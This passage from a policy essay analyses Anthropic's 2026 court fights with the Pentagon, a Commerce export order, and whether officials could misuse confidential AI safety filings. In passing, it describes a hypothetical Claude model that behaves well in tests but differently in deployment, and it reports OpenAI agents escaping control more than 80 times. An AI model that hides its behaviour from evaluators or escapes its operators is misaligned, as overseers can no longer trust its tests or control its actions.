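Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He objected to Anthropic's contract terms and to an executive's questions about how the military had used Claude in one operation. He also wrote that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

In the lawsuit, Anthropic contradicted his main technical claim with evidence that it cannot see, change or switch off a model once the department has installed it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. The government argued instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. The remaining difference between Anthropic and its rivals was the department's stated distrust of Anthropic,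 based partly on the company's public statements.

On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She also found that it had denied the company a fair chance to respond and had gone beyond what the 2010 law allowed. Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, to say that they were "very close" to a deal, and this counted against the government. Lin stressed that the department could still buy its AI from another company.

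The closest thing to a safety filing in this dispute was a 15 January email in which Amodei described how Claude behaves and how it fails. Nothing in Lin's account suggests that officials used it against the company. They relied on the contract talks, Anthropic's public statements, the executive's questions and, in court, the leaked staff memo.

The government put its entire record of the decision on the court's public docket, including the emails between Amodei and Michael. If a developer sues over retaliation, some of what it told officials in private may therefore become public.

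### The government's defence and the second court

The government argued that it had punished Anthropic for refusing contract terms, not for its opinions. Hegseth had ordered in January that all the department's AI contracts must allow any lawful use, so the demand was not specific to Anthropic. The company had campaigned for AI safety for years, yet the department acted only after the company rejected the new terms. The government said officials would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had rejected them without saying so publicly. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque" at a hearing on 30 July. If the military cannot fully inspect a model, it has more reason to care about the intentions of the company that trained the model.

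Lin found several problems with this defence. An ultimatum makes sense only if accepting it removes the threat, but the government told her it feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract said. The two restrictions had also been in place for about two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a high security clearance and recorded no supply chain concerns. The government pointed out that it had kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements. Lin thought this weakened the government's case, because officials still willing to sign a contract with Anthropic could hardly have believed the company was a saboteur.

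Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, passed in 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges to such decisions. On 25 September that court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The 2018 law covers the risk that any person might "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its functions. The majority decided that the person need not have a bad motive, and that it was enough that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do by training each new version.

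The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting regulation. Lin had instead defined the speech to include Anthropic's public defence of its two restrictions, which is much harder to separate from the refusal than a general campaign for AI regulation.

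Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the 2018 law. CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that she thought Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception. According to Bot Mutiny, she warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat.

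Both cases remain open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, the government appealed Lin's March temporary order, and that appeal was still open in October.

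Until higher courts decide, Lin's judgment blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated business, but the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain stands. Congress may also intervene. In July a defence bill contained language against designating an American company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

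### If a safety violation had been on file

The government had almost nothing in writing when Lin ruled against it. In two hypothetical versions of the case, the department holds a confidential filing from Anthropic, dated December 2025, that admits a failure. In the first, the company had reported an incident 12 days late. In the second, it had discovered that a Claude model supplied to the department behaved well in tests but differently in use.

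The table estimates how each filing would have affected the findings in Lin's judgment.

| Lin's finding | With the late report on file | With the hidden behaviour on file |
|---|---|---|
| The department had recorded no supply-chain concern before the dispute | Mostly still true | No longer true |
| Officials linked the punishment to Anthropic's public statements | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The government failed to prove that it would have acted anyway | Probably unchanged | Could go the other way for the designation |
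| Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law on sabotage | Unchanged | Probably unchanged, since an accident is not sabotage |
| Hegseth had no power to ban contractors' unrelated business | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Unchanged | Weaker, if the danger was urgent |

The broadest measures would probably have failed with or without a safety failure. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic, and a safety failure would not have given him that authority.

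A true violation would have made the finding of retaliation less secure, but it would not have ended the case by itself, because Lin applied the ordinary retaliation test and not the stricter probable-cause rule. A report of hidden behaviour would have matched the danger that Michael described, and the department could have argued that it would drop any supplier with such a record. It would have struggled to argue this over a late report, unless it also dropped other suppliers for late reports.

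The date officials read the filing would also matter. The government tried to use Amodei's leaked memo in court, but the article that published it was dated 4 March, a day after Hegseth made his determination. Lin saw no sign that officials had known of the memo when they acted. Officials who want to use a filing to justify a decision therefore need to find it before they decide, so a hostile official has a reason to read a critic's filings early.

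Anthropic's strongest evidence was what officials wrote. If Hegseth had posted nothing and sent a two-page letter citing Anthropic's own report of hidden behaviour in Claude, Anthropic would have been disputing its own report, with little evidence of motive except the timing.

The D.C. Circuit's decision gives some idea of how such a case might go. The government had publicly insulted the same company, but this time it had a reason that fit the law, and it won. But that reason was a contract dispute rather than a safety violation, and the judges deferred heavily to the military on national security. A state attorney general enforcing SB 53 could not expect as much deference.

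### Two models offline in June

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order gave the company 90 minutes to comply. A company that cannot check every user's citizenship can obey such an order only by blocking everyone, and Anthropic took both models offline worldwide.

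The administration cited national security. According to Anthropic, officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards against misuse. Press reports traced the concern to a warning from Amazon. Amazon was not an obvious opponent of Anthropic, which had listed Amazon's cloud business as an affiliate, according to a court docket in the Northern District of California. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

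The government did not publish the order or explain its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) names a 2018 export law as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent many such letters about computer chips bound for China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

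If other models had the same weakness, it is unclear why the government acted only against Anthropic. One innocent explanation is that Amazon's warning covered only Anthropic's models. Another is that officials thought the same flaw was more dangerous in a more capable model. Some observers suspected the government was targeting Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon.

The order's timing does little to show whether it was retaliation. Anthropic asked Lin for a final judgment on 10 June, two days before the order, but the dispute had by then produced so many public events that almost any date would have fallen near one. Other parts of the government had also been working with Anthropic on its Mythos models since April, which suggests there was no general campaign against the company. The evidence of retaliation is therefore much weaker than in the Pentagon case, where officials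 said openly what had angered them.

If the press reports are right, the information came from another company, not from anything Anthropic had filed. Such a tip can be worse for a developer than its own filing, because the developer can word a filing carefully and knows what it contains, but may never see what somebody else told the government.

A filing could start the same process in future. A developer that finds a serious jailbreak in a model that only its staff use might describe it in a quarterly summary for New York. From January 2027, New York's AI office may pass such summaries to federal agencies, and the Commerce Department could then send the developer a private letter based on that summary.

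### Rules that only some companies have seen

The voluntary federal scheme for reviewing new models gives officials another chance to treat developers unequally. Protect Democracy alleges in its lawsuit that selected companies have seen the scheme's rules, while their competitors and the public have not. Companies that know how officials decide which models to test can prepare for the tests, an advantage over smaller developers that have not seen the rules.

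There is no public evidence that officials have used the scheme to reward allies. Anthropic was suing the government in August when it and other companies reviewed the draft with officials, which is some evidence against favouritism. But this is evidence only about access to the draft. Officials could still test a critic's models more slowly or ask it harder questions, and outsiders could not compare its treatment with that of other companies.

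If Protect Democracy wins, outsiders could check whether the rules are fair as written. They would probably not see the companies' answers or test results, because the Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential business information and properly classified material. Checking how officials apply the rules would require an inspector general or a congressional committee that could compare several companies' files.

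### OpenAI publishes its own incidents

OpenAI has reduced the value of a leak by publishing accounts of incidents involving its own agents. After it published its report on the Hugging Face attack, an official who leaked a confidential summary of the same events would have revealed little new.

Publishing did not protect OpenAI from Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit over the attack. His complaint cites OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times. This is the clearest known case of an official publicising safety information that an AI developer had given the government. But the figure seems to have come from his investigation, not from a safety filing, and he used it openly in a case about the same subject.

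There is no sign that Bonta was punishing OpenAI for criticism. The company had publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53, and the attack gave him an obvious reason to investigate. But the figure of 80 has the same weakness as the leaked count of 60 escapes in the Alder example, because readers do not know how many tests OpenAI ran.

Publishing the facts first protects a developer from leaks best when it publishes all of them. If it publishes one incident and leaves out 20 others, the omission may become a bigger story than the incidents. If its rivals publish nothing, it also gets the bad publicity alone. Some facts are too dangerous to publish, such as an unfixed jailbreak, so the developer still depends on the government to keep them secret.

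### The missing case

There appears to be no documented case of an official leaking an AI developer's confidential safety filing, or using one to favour or punish the developer. The argument that officials might misuse these filings therefore rests on what officials have done with other information and in other industries.

The lack of a case of officials misusing developers' confidential filings is only weak evidence that the filings are safe from misuse. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, New York's law has not yet taken effect, and so few incidents qualify for reporting that officials may hold hardly any reports.

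Misuse could also leave no public trace. If an official privately threatened a developer and the developer gave in, neither would have a reason to disclose it. Favourable treatment of a developer is just as hard to detect. California has taken no visible action on the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, but that could be because prosecutors found the case weak, are still investigating or have other priorities.

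Even so, officials have had serious disputes with AI developers in 2026 without needing safety filings to pursue them. This weakens the strongest form of the argument about misuse of these filings.

### Do officials need filings?

Officials who control contracts and export licences can already put far more pressure on AI developers than they could by penalising a late incident report. Hegseth threatened to cut Anthropic off from the whole federal government, and the Commerce Department took two of the company's main products offline in an afternoon. A $1 million fine under SB 53 would add almost nothing to that pressure. Anyone worried about political pressure on developers might therefore do better to focus on limiting officials' power over contracts and export licences than on SB 53.

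Filings would give the government better legal cover. It lost before Judge Lin largely because its reasons were thin, late and inconsistent. A developer's own dated admission would not have those weaknesses, and officials could cite the filing without discussing their motives.

How useful a safety filing is as cover depends on which law officials are using. As the D.C. Circuit reads the 2018 supply-chain law, a company's refusal of an important contract term can be reason enough to act against it, so a filing would add little. Anthropic argues that this leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the full court overturns the decision, federal officials will need better reasons, and filings will become more useful to them.

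Confidential filings could make export controls more powerful. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department can send private letters only if it finds that an activity may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The catastrophic risk summaries that developers file under SB 53 cover the same subject. If a developer candidly reported that its model could help someone make a pathogen, the report would provide much of the government's justification for a letter. The government might have a good reason to act on such a report, which would make a bad motive harder to prove.

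Unlike federal officials, state officials cannot use export controls or defence contracts to put pressure on a developer. A California attorney general would have to rely on subpoenas, lawsuits and publicity, and a filing could help with all three. But California's filings are short, the developer writes them, and they go to the staff of the governor, who is elected separately from the attorney general.

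A developer that sells nothing to the government could ignore a threat to its federal contracts, but it would still have to file in California and New York if it met their size thresholds. Officials could then use those filings to pressure it. They could also use an export order if it had foreign users.
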